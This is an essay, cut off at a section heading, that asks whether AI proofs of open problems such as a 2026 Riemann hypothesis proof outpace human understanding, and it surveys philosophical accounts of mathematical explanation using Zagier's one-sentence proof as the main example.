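# Does AI Progress on Open Mathematical Problems Show a Widening Gap Between Capability and Understanding?

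## The 2026 results and the three gaps in question

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until November 2026. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes, which are the whole numbers above 1 that have no factors except 1 and themselves. The hypothesis, as Maier (2026) states it in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, is that every point where the function equals zero, apart from some trivial cases, has real part 1/2, so all these points fall on one vertical line when plotted. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

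On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, with no written paper. The next day, before anyone had read the argument, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code was correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance.

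Many people took this as a sign that what machines can do is outpacing what anyone understands. Markianos (2026) had made the same point six weeks earlier, after OpenAI released a large set of results, in an article headlined *AI is solving math problems faster than humans can understand the solutions*. The Riemann proof was a much more striking example. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, expects the code to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but adds that "no one knows where or what". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof is supposed to give people insight, which this one has not done. The complaint reflects an old view of what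 mathematics is for. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes his motto from the geometer Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves".

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "understanding", and it matters who is supposed to understand what. Seeing why requires some knowledge of how the results are produced.

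### How an AI system finds a proof

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes much of the published mathematical literature. Models with only this training wrote fluent mathematics full of mistakes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a lecture on the history of AI-assisted mathematics, lists what developers have added since.

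One addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each attempt by something it can check, such as whether the final number is right or whether Lean accepts the proof. Further training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Earlier training of this kind relied on people's ratings of the answers. The automatic score measures only success, so a model gets the same credit whether or not it understands the mathematics, and whether or not a reader could follow its working.

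Developers also let the trained model use far more computing time on each question and use other programs for algebra, arithmetic and proof checking. The search can be quite simple. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Liam Price, an enthusiast who studied some mathematics before dropping out of college, asked a chatbot for a solution, had a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeated the process until he got a workable solution.

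Companies automate this loop and run many copies of a model, called agents, at once. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, and in August 2026 a Claude research model raised that lower bound to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model first tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subagents, and produced 31 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in total. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For a very long proof, the agents must also divide the work. According to Anthropic, when Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, each unit of work was a single theorem statement, posted as a node in a shared graph that recorded which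 statements depended on which. The finished graph held 29,511 theorems.

How much people contribute varies a good deal. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Even in the guided case, the balance shifted towards Claude as the work went on. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In it, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

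### Formal and written proofs

The last stage, when there is one, is a formal proof, which is written so that a program can check every step against fixed rules. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition that goes back about a century to David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ must either be on a list of axioms fixed in advance or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Checking the sequence only requires comparing strings of symbols, not understanding what they mean.

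Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, uses a different logical system from Hilbert's but follows the same principle. A core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. As He explains, someone who lacks part of a proof can write "sorry" in its place and carry on, so a proof counts as finished only when no "sorry" remains. Volunteers have built a shared library of Lean definitions and theorems called Mathlib. By 2025 it already included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), so the statement to be proved was public and fixed before anyone had a proof.

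A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, meant for human readers. For example, a written proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might be one line: the numbers are 2a and 2b, and 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A formal proof, which has to be reliable without depending on readers' understanding, must define "even" (n is even if there is a whole number k with n = 2k), give a + b as the k for the sum, and justify the equation by the rule for multiplying out brackets. Readers of the written proof supply these details without noticing, and in a research paper they supply many more. De Toffoli and Duede describe written proofs as often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and small mistakes, but reliable on the whole because other mathematicians understand the ideas and can check them.

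A formal proof is longer than a written one because it can't simply cite a published theorem and must include a proof of anything that Mathlib does not already contain. Anthropic reports that Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, although people had proved the theorem decades earlier. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are therefore a poor measure of how far its ideas lie beyond human reach. The page count that circulated with the proof is also a poor measure. Alpöge first said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, then called the figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at 60,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, according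 to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its Navier–Stokes results into Lean, but Pagel notes that just under half of the company's results this year came with Lean proofs.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the tipping point in July 2025, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Olympiad problems are hard puzzles with known answers, so success there did not mean that the models could do research. The later entries in this timeline all concern then-open questions. Two of them, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. Tao's *Unforced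 Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers the three results that came out on 20 November.

| Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Several AI models solve five of the six Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score | Quanta Magazine |
| 4 January 2026 | Two enthusiasts in their early twenties, using GPT-5.2 Pro, solve Erdős problem 728, on divisibility | Quanta Magazine |
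| 20 May 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model disproves Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, on points in the plane | Quanta Magazine |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, on polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions | He |
| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI announces ten further results by an unreleased model, Astra | Quanta Magazine |
| August 2026 | An internal Claude model shows that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | He |
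| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Computational Complexity |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems | He |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, prove that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down with no outside force; with Matei Coiculescu they prove the same for the related Euler equations | Tao |
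| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalized version | Tao |
| 24 November 2026 | OpenAI proves that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a measure of how hard it is to multiply large matrices, is exactly 9/4 | Pagel |

### Three gaps

Capability, meaning what a system can reliably accomplish regardless of what goes on inside it, grew over these months. In human mathematics, people seldom needed to distinguish capability from understanding. De Toffoli and Duede observe that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without some grasp of the ideas that make it true, and those ideas could then pass to other people. The author could usually also say something about how they thought of the proof. An AI system can produce a theorem without grasping the ideas behind it, passing them on to people, or being able to say how it found the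 proof, and any one of these can be missing while the others are present.

Machine understanding is a model's own grasp of the mathematics it produces, if it has any. A gap here would mean that models prove theorems they do not grasp, somewhat as a student can pass an exam by imitating past papers. Only evidence about the model is relevant, such as whether it still performs well when someone changes the problem. Mathematicians' confusion about a proof does not show whether the model understands it.

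Understanding of the result is people's grasp of why a theorem is true and how its proof works. Buzzard's remark and most of the commentary on the Riemann proof are about this kind of understanding. It comes in degrees, and Tao lists the three results of 20 November by how "digested" they are, with the human-readable Euler proof first and the Riemann proof last. It also takes time. Four days after the release, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was still too long, broad and rough for anyone to say what it would teach.

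Understanding of the machine is people's knowledge of how a model arrives at its output. Some of the alarm about the Riemann proof concerns this kind of understanding. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who fears that the methods behind the proof will carry over to anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Williams allows that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Number theorists will not settle that disagreement by studying the proof, because a proof shows why a theorem holds but not what happened in the network that produced the proof.

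One step of the Riemann proof shows how the three gaps differ. The argument repeats a certain construction in a chain, and Claude proposed that the chain should have length √X for a sum over primes up to size X. Alpöge singled this out as the line that would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Claude may have grasped why √X was the right length, at a time when no person could have explained the whole proof, or it may have tried many lengths and kept the one that worked. If number theorists find the reason for √X and teach it to their students, they will understand the result but still not know which of the two happened inside the model. Researchers who study neural networks might find that out without being able to follow the number theory.

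A single case cannot show that a gap is widening, because widening is a trend. Pagel's count of famous open problems does show a trend in capability. About three were solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 were solved in 2026, all with AI. Showing a widening gap also requires a measure of understanding that rises more slowly over the same period, for each of the three gaps. The newest result is also the one that people have had the least time to study. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had substantially improved on the unit distance result within weeks. If each new result opens a gap that closes that quickly, there will always be a proof that nobody understands yet, even if the gap is not growing.

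## What it means to understand a theorem or a proof

People can know that a theorem is true without having seen a proof, by trusting a textbook or a proof checker. If Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, people who accepted the result for that reason alone would know only that it is true. To follow a proof, a reader has to go through it line by line and confirm that each step is valid. A reader who understands how the proof works can also say what each part is for and which part matters most to the argument. Even that reader may not know why the theorem holds if the proof relies on a trick that seems to have little to do with the subject.

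Mathematicians distinguished following a proof from understanding it long before they had computers. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that some people say "I understand" as soon as they have checked each step, but that most are more exacting and want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another" (quoted in Hamami and Morris, 2023, *Understanding in Mathematics*). Even a short proof can therefore be logically correct without being intelligible.

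### A proof that is easy to check and hard to understand

Some primes are sums of two squares: 5 = 4 + 1, 13 = 9 + 4 and 17 = 16 + 1. Pierre de Fermat stated in the seventeenth century that every prime of the form 4k + 1, where k is a whole number, is such a sum. In *A One-Sentence Proof*, Zagier (1990) proves this in a single sentence, whose steps are as follows.

Let p = 4k + 1 be a prime, and let S be the set of triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = p. S is finite because none of the three numbers can exceed p. To prove that p is a sum of two squares, it is enough to show that S contains a triple with y = z, because then p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)².

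The proof does this with involutions. An involution is a map that returns every element to where it started when applied twice. It pairs up the elements of a finite set, except for those it leaves unmoved, called fixed points. The size of the set and the number of fixed points are therefore both odd or both even.

One involution on S swaps y and z, so its fixed points are exactly the triples with y = z. The other changes (x, y, z) according to the size of x:

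- when x is less than y − z, the new triple is (x + 2z, z, y − x − z)
- when x lies between y − z and 2y, it is (2y − x, y, x − y + z)
- when x is greater than 2y, it is (x − 2y, x − y + z, y)

School algebra shows that each line gives another triple in S. On the middle line, for instance, (2y − x)² + 4y(x − y + z) multiplies out to x² + 4yz. The borderline cases x = y − z and x = 2y cannot occur, because they would make p a perfect square or a multiple of 4. Only the middle line can leave a triple unchanged, and only if x = y. Then p = x(x + 4z), and since p is prime, x must be 1 and z must be k. The map therefore has exactly one fixed point, (1, 1, k). Since one is odd, S has an odd number of elements, which means the swap also has an odd number of fixed points. It therefore has at least one, and that triple gives the two squares.

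For p = 13, k is 3 and S has three members: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The three-line map fixes (1, 1, 3) and exchanges the other two. The swap fixes (3, 1, 1) and exchanges the other two. The triple (3, 1, 1) gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 9 + 4.

A patient teenager can check all of this, but will still have no idea why anyone would think of x² + 4yz, where the three-line map came from, or what a remainder of 1 on division by 4 has to do with squares. The computer scientist Richard Lipton remarks in *Happy St Patrick's Day and sum of squares* (2009) that the argument clearly works when you read it carefully but seems magical when you look away. Elsholtz tries to "demystify" it by showing how someone might have arrived at its details, which would be pointless if checking the steps were enough to understand the proof. Part of the mystery arises because the one-sentence proof leaves out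 its history. Zagier simplified an earlier proof by Roger Heath-Brown, who had drawn on work by Joseph Liouville.

### What a more explanatory proof adds

A picture makes the three-line map easier to understand. For each triple, draw a square of side x and attach four rectangles, one on each side, like the sails of a windmill. Each rectangle starts at a corner of the square, runs for a length y along the side (past its end if y is larger than x), and sticks out by z. The total area is x² + 4yz, so the members of S correspond to the windmills of area p.

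Most windmill outlines can be cut up in two ways. For p = 13, the triple (3, 1, 1) is a 3-by-3 square with a unit square attached to each side. The triple (1, 3, 1) has the same outline, cut into a unit square in the middle and four 3-by-1 rectangles around it. Zagier's map takes each windmill to the other one with the same outline, and the three lines of algebra only give the new measurements. The exception is a plain cross, which can be cut in only one way. Its middle square must have side 1, because p is prime, and its four arms must have length k.

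A reader who pictures the windmills can grasp how the proof works and could rebuild the formula after forgetting it. It is less clear why the theorem holds. Primes of the form 4k + 1 enter the proof only because a cross with a unit square in the middle and four arms of length k has area 4k + 1.

A different proof gives a better reason. It uses the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this system a sum of two squares factorises as a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi), so the question is whether p, which is prime among the ordinary whole numbers, factorises in the larger system. *Sum of Two Squares* gives the argument, which starts from the fact that if p = 4k + 1, then p divides n² + 1 for some whole number n. For p = 13, n = 5 works because 5² + 1 = 26 = 2 × 13. Then 13 divides (5 + i)(5 − i) but divides neither factor. A Gaussian prime that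 divides a product must divide one of its factors (this needs a separate proof, by division with remainder), so 13 is not a Gaussian prime. It factorises as 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) = 9 + 4. For primes of the form 4k + 3, no such n exists. The remainder when p is divided by 4 matters because it determines whether any perfect square leaves the same remainder as −1 on division by p.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, discusses the ancient observation that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. For example, 5 × 13 = 65 = 8² + 1². One can prove this by multiplying out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranging the result as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², but Avigad says that this leaves the result mysterious. With Gaussian integers the proof takes one line, because multiplying two of them multiplies the corresponding sums of squares. That line requires a new number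 system and some theory about it, so a more explanatory proof can easily be longer than a mysterious one.

### Theories of explanatory proof

An explanatory proof shows why a theorem is true as well as that it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, the idea goes back to Aristotle, and in late antiquity Proclus used it to criticise Euclid. Euclid extends one side of a triangle to prove that its angles add up to two right angles. Proclus objected that the angles would have the same sum even if nobody extended the side, so the extension cannot be the cause.

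Mark Steiner gave the first modern theory of explanatory proof in 1978. On his view, an explanatory proof depends on a "characterizing property", one that singles out the thing in question within a family of similar things, and varying that property must produce proofs of related theorems. The Gaussian proof fits this theory well, because it depends on −1 behaving like a square, and replacing −1 with −2 gives a theorem about primes of the form a² + 2b². But mathematicians have also adapted the involution trick to primes of that form, so the ability to generalise does not separate the two proofs as clearly as Steiner's theory requires. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected more broadly that whether a proof explains depends on the context. A defender can answer that context determines which "why" question a person is asking. Once the question is why the remainder on division by 4 matters,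 the Gaussian proof answers it better than Zagier's, whoever asks. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* reports that Steiner's theory is no longer popular, and criticises his assumption that mathematical explanations are always proofs.

Marc Lange doubts that all explanatory proofs share one pattern, and looks instead for features that matter in particular cases. If a theorem has a striking symmetry, for example, an explanatory proof traces it to a symmetry in the set-up. When a polynomial equation has real coefficients, as x² + 1 = 0 does, its non-real solutions come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. A page of algebra can prove this, but Lange's explanation is that the rules of arithmetic stay the same if one replaces i by −i throughout, so whatever holds of one solution holds of its partner. Otávio Bueno and Melisa Vivanco object that it is unclear why this feature counts as a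 symmetry, and suggest that the proof simply depends on an appropriate feature of the structure. Their complaint about the word is fair, but Lange's contrast still holds, since exchanging i and −i accounts for the pairs in a way that the page of algebra does not.

Philip Kitcher's theory treats mathematics as a whole and holds that to explain is to unify. The best explanations belong to the collection of argument patterns that yields the most results from the fewest patterns. This would account for the appeal of the Gaussian integers, which cover both Fermat's theorem and the product rule. But some very general methods strike mathematicians as unexplanatory. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel worked with real closed fields, number systems that share the basic algebra of the real numbers. A standard way to prove a statement about all of them is to prove it for the real numbers and then transfer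 it by a general theorem. Brumfiel refused to use this method because he thought such proofs establish results without explaining them outside the case of the real numbers. Kitcher's defenders can reply that he also required patterns to be stringent. The pattern "prove it somehow for the real numbers, then transfer" places almost no limit on the first half of the argument, so it unifies less than it appears to.

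### Thurston on the aim of mathematics

Unlike Steiner, Lange and Kitcher, who look for explanation in the mathematics, Thurston looks for understanding in people. His 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, begins by replacing the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a massive computation. Thurston thinks the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth.

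Thurston treats understanding as varied and personal. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, an instantaneous speed and a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and says there is no reason for the list ever to stop. These ways of thinking spread much faster through conversation than through papers. Specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, while the written version takes hours or days to read.

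He also describes a case in which understanding declined as theorems accumulated. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic results about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a style that assumed background few readers had. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field. By 1994, he thought, few people understood nearly as much about foliations as specialists had at the field's peak. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he mailed informal notes to a list that grew to about 1,200 people.

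Thurston cared about rigour, though he is easily quoted as if he did not. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited his work in an article critical of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn say that he describes the kind of understanding a teacher might want to instil in students and steers the discussion away from reliability. Thurston's essay already contains a reply. He does not want weaker standards of proof, and he argues that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, since they are poor at checking formal correctness and good at sensing where an argument is weak. Proof checkers have since weakened this link between reliability and understanding by letting mathematicians verify proofs they do not understand, but that does not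 make understanding any less valuable to them.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad concludes that understanding consists of abilities to reason mathematically. When pressed to explain what it means for a student to understand complex analysis, he says, people describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. By the same test, he says, Riemann's work on the zeta function advanced understanding because it enabled others to prove the prime number theorem in 1896, which describes how primes become less frequent among larger numbers.

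In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that people commonly have in mind when they say someone understands a proof, and he left the list open-ended. The table applies each ability to Zagier's proof.

| Ability | What it would mean for Zagier's proof |
|---|---|
| Answer challenges and fill in details | Show that x = 2y cannot happen |
| Give an overview | Explain that one set is paired off in two ways, and that an odd one out in the first forces one in the second |
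| Put the proof in other terms | Replace triples with windmills |
| Separate key steps from routine ones | Pick out the three-line map as the key idea |
| Explain why a step is natural | Point out that 4yz becomes a square when y = z |
| Give natural examples | Work through p = 13 |
| Say where the assumptions matter | Try 21, which is 4 × 5 + 1 but not prime: the map has two fixed points, (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1), and the argument fails |
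| Relate it to a parallel argument | Compare it with fixed-point theorems in topology, as Zagier does |
| Generalise the result | Adapt the method to primes of the form a² + 2b² |
| Calculate what the theorem says exists | Find the two squares for a given prime |
| Draw a diagram | Sketch the windmills of area 13 |

Zagier warns that his proof gives no method for finding the squares, but someone who understands involutions well can still derive one from it. They would start from (1, 1, k) and apply the swap and the three-line map in turn until the swap changes nothing. For 17 this produces (1, 1, 4), (1, 4, 1), (3, 1, 2), (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2), so 17 = 1 + 16. Anyone who worked out this method unaided would show more understanding than someone who had memorised the proof.

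One objection is that abilities are only symptoms of understanding. Researchers in mathematics education distinguish procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out a calculation, from a deeper conceptual knowledge that lets a student cope with unfamiliar problems. Avigad replies that coping with unfamiliar problems is also an ability, and that a good enough description of someone's abilities would explain their performance as well as record it. This reply seems right, if incomplete, and it implies that a short test proves little, since the abilities that matter most are the ones that carry over to new cases.

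### Grasping the plan

Hamami and Morris describe the plan of a proof as a tree. The aim of proving the theorem is at the top, and it branches into smaller aims until it reaches steps that one can simply take. On their account, a reader who understands the proof must reconstruct this tree and be able to get from each aim to the smaller ones below it by her own reasoning. She understands the proof more fully the more of the plan she has recovered.

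This explains why Zagier's proof is hard to understand. The tree is easy to recover: to write p as two squares, find a triple with y = z; to find one, show that S has an odd number of members; to show that, find an involution with a single fixed point. The reader gets stuck on why the proof uses the set S and the three-line map. Hamami and Morris find the same problem in James McKay's short 1959 proof of a theorem about groups, which are systems with an operation that behaves like multiplication. McKay's proof introduces a strange set of lists without warning. His introduction supplies the remedy by looking first at the simplest case, where the pattern is visible in a multiplication table.

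But a proof may have no plan behind it, if someone hit on it by luck or a program produced it. Hamami and Morris answer that readers can proceed as if there were a plan and build one themselves. Later mathematicians did this for some arguments by Euler and Gauss, using ideas from group theory that neither man had. Hamami and Morris think the approach also works for proofs by language models, and illustrate it with a proof by induction from a model called NaturalProver. That proof is only a few lines long and looks just like a student's. So a plan can come after the proof, but some machine proofs may have no plan small enough for a person to hold in mind.

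### Understanding as compression

On another view, understanding depends on compression. The neuroscientist Tony Zador argues in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* that a good theory is a short description of a much larger body of observations. People can run a short theory in their heads, and this produces the feeling of understanding. Newton's single law of gravity covered the planets, falling apples and the tides. AI models can hold far more information than a person can, so they have less need to compress it. Zador describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces, it produced a different law of gravity for each subset of the data.

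In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador extends the idea to mathematics and suggests that a proof nobody can follow may be like a prediction made without understanding. Yet Zagier's proof is a single sentence, and people who can recite it still feel that they do not understand it. This is consistent with the compression view if compression is measured by how much a person must remember to rebuild the argument. Someone who knows the windmill picture can derive the three-line map from it instead of memorizing an arbitrary formula.

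The feeling of understanding is a weaker foundation than compression, because people can feel that they understand an argument that is wrong. Chirimuuta notes in *Prediction vs. Understanding* that the philosopher Carl Hempel regarded understanding as subjective and peripheral to the philosophy of science, although scientists often describe it as their central aim. Compression better accounts for what a person can rebuild and reuse, and the feeling is a common side effect.

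### What would count as understanding in a machine

Most of these accounts were not written with machines in mind, and those of Steiner, Lange and Kitcher are more about proofs than about the people who read them. The table extends each account by inferring what evidence it would require.

| Account | Evidence in a person | Evidence in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Thurston | Thinks more clearly about the subject and can pass the ideas on | Only its effect on people: whether they understand more because of its work |
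| Steiner and Lange | Can say which feature a theorem depends on | Produces proofs that depend on such a feature, and can tell them from proofs that do not |
| Kitcher | Derives many results from a few patterns | Reuses a general argument where a separate trick for each case would also work |
| Avigad | Has the listed abilities, including on unfamiliar problems | The same |
| Hamami and Morris | Recovers the plan and can reason from each aim to the next | The same, provided that it reasons from aims and does not merely hit on steps that work |
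| Compression | Can rebuild a proof from a small idea | Has a compact general rule inside it, where Vafa's network had a patchwork |

Avigad's account applies most readily to machines. He wants to describe the abilities without regard to what has them, and he names neural networks alongside students and communities of mathematicians. Researchers can therefore test a model's understanding much as a teacher tests a student's. Hamami and Morris also allow that machines could understand, but they require more than a correct answer, since a system could reach one by trying every possibility. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) uses Zagier's proof to make a similar point. A model whose internal states tracked every logical step could confirm that the proof is valid and still be unable to explain why the set S was a natural choice. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that tracking states is not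 enough for understanding, not that AI models cannot understand.

Thurston's standard is deliberately about human understanding. In a 2010 post reproduced in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that mathematics exists only in "a living community of mathematicians". A machine could contribute a great deal to such a community, as a textbook does, whether or not it understands anything. An account that required the experience of insight would also exclude machines, unless they have experiences, and no mathematical test could settle whether they do. Avigad mentions the "aha moment" that the Gaussian proof produces, but his definition does not depend on it.

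The accounts therefore disagree about what we would need to learn about Claude's choice of √X in the Riemann proof. On Avigad's view, we would ask the model what goes wrong with a shorter or longer chain, then change the problem and see whether it adjusts the length correctly. Hamami and Morris would also want to know whether it had a reason for trying √X in the first place. For Thurston, the choice becomes part of mathematical understanding when number theorists can explain it to one another.

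## Whether a hard problem can be solved without understanding

Questioning a model about its choice of √X takes time, and access to the model. People have used two quicker arguments to decide what a model understands without asking it anything. One starts from its success:

1. Experts tried for decades to solve the problem and failed.
2. Nothing can solve a problem like that without understanding the solution.
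3. The model solved it.
4. So the model understands its solution.

The other starts from its silence:

1. The model produced a proof and did not explain it.
2. Anyone who understands a proof can explain it.
3. So the model does not understand its proof.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false.

The argument from success often appears as a joke. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive term from 2021 for language models, implying that they string likely words together without grasping their meaning. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) used the term ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, published on the day of the release. So many readers took it as an insult to the models that he had to add a note explaining that he was being sarcastic.

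Both of the argument's main premises have serious support. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a commentary by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the combinatorialist Noga Alon says he thinks everyone in combinatorial geometry had worked on the unit distance problem before OpenAI's model settled it. The second premise fits the history De Toffoli and Duede describe, in which proof and understanding went together, but humans then either proved the theorems themselves or directed the work.

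### Machines that succeed without understanding

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a person types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next stored line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. A mathematical version would store a proof of every provable statement up to a certain length. If the Riemann hypothesis is provable, this machine would print a proof on request, but few people would say it understood the mathematics.

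The difficulty is filling the table. Block imagined programmers writing the conversations, so the good sense in the replies was theirs, but no programmer could have supplied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A program could search for one by generating every string of symbols in order of length and keeping those that a proof checker accepts. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that such a search eventually finds a proof whenever one exists, but is usually hopelessly slow. So something could in principle solve an open problem without understanding it, and the second premise, if true, is true because of practical limits.

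John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument is about meaning. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to answer written questions in Chinese. His answers are excellent, but he understands none of them. Similarly, a clerk could carry out Claude's arithmetic by hand and copy out a Lean proof without knowing what a prime is. Searle's critics reply that the person following the rules is only one part of the system, and that nobody expects a single neuron to understand number theory either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese.

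Philosophers still disagree about who won that exchange, but it hardly matters here. If Searle is right, no program understands anything merely by running, however well it answers questions about its proof. We therefore can't use his argument to distinguish a program that had a reason for choosing √X from one that found it by trial and error, which is the difference mathematicians want to know about.

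Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" more closely describes how developers train models. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without understanding optics or flight, by keeping what worked. Reinforcement learning also keeps what works, and its scoring does not require comprehension. However, natural selection also produced people, who do comprehend things. Since a mindless process can produce something that understands, how a model was trained does not settle whether it understands. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many layers of competence.

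Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, succeeded at a hard problem without understanding it. Douglas Hofstadter had guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Until then, every strong player had understood the game, but that turned out to be evidence about people rather than about what chess requires. The second premise is supported by the same kind of evidence in mathematics.

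Zador thinks Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis resembles Deep Blue's, because a proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. But a chess program can stop after a dozen or so moves and estimate who is winning by counting pieces. Nobody has such a formula for a half-finished proof, and the next step could be any definition or intermediate statement that someone might write down.

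### The size of the search

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with 20 plausible options at each. There are 20¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹³⁰. A billion computers that had each tried a billion paths a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them. More than one path may lead to a proof, but even if 10⁵⁰ did, a blind search would need about 10⁸⁰ attempts.

An effort limited to ten billion attempts would have to cut the 20 options at each step to an average of about 1.26, which is like having two options at a third of the steps and one at the rest.

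Breaking the proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If intermediate statements divide it into ten stretches of ten steps, a blind search of each stretch covers 20¹⁰ paths, about 10¹³, and all ten together take about 10¹⁴. A large computer could search that many if each attempt takes little computation. But a person or program has to choose the intermediate statements, and most choices would be false, useless or as hard to prove as the original theorem.

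So luck and speed can't explain these results by themselves. The system must discard nearly all the options before exploring them, which computer scientists call pruning the search tree. This supports a weaker version of the second premise, that nothing solves such a problem without good pruning. With this weaker premise, the argument from success reaches its conclusion only if good pruning is a form of understanding.

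### Whether good pruning is understanding

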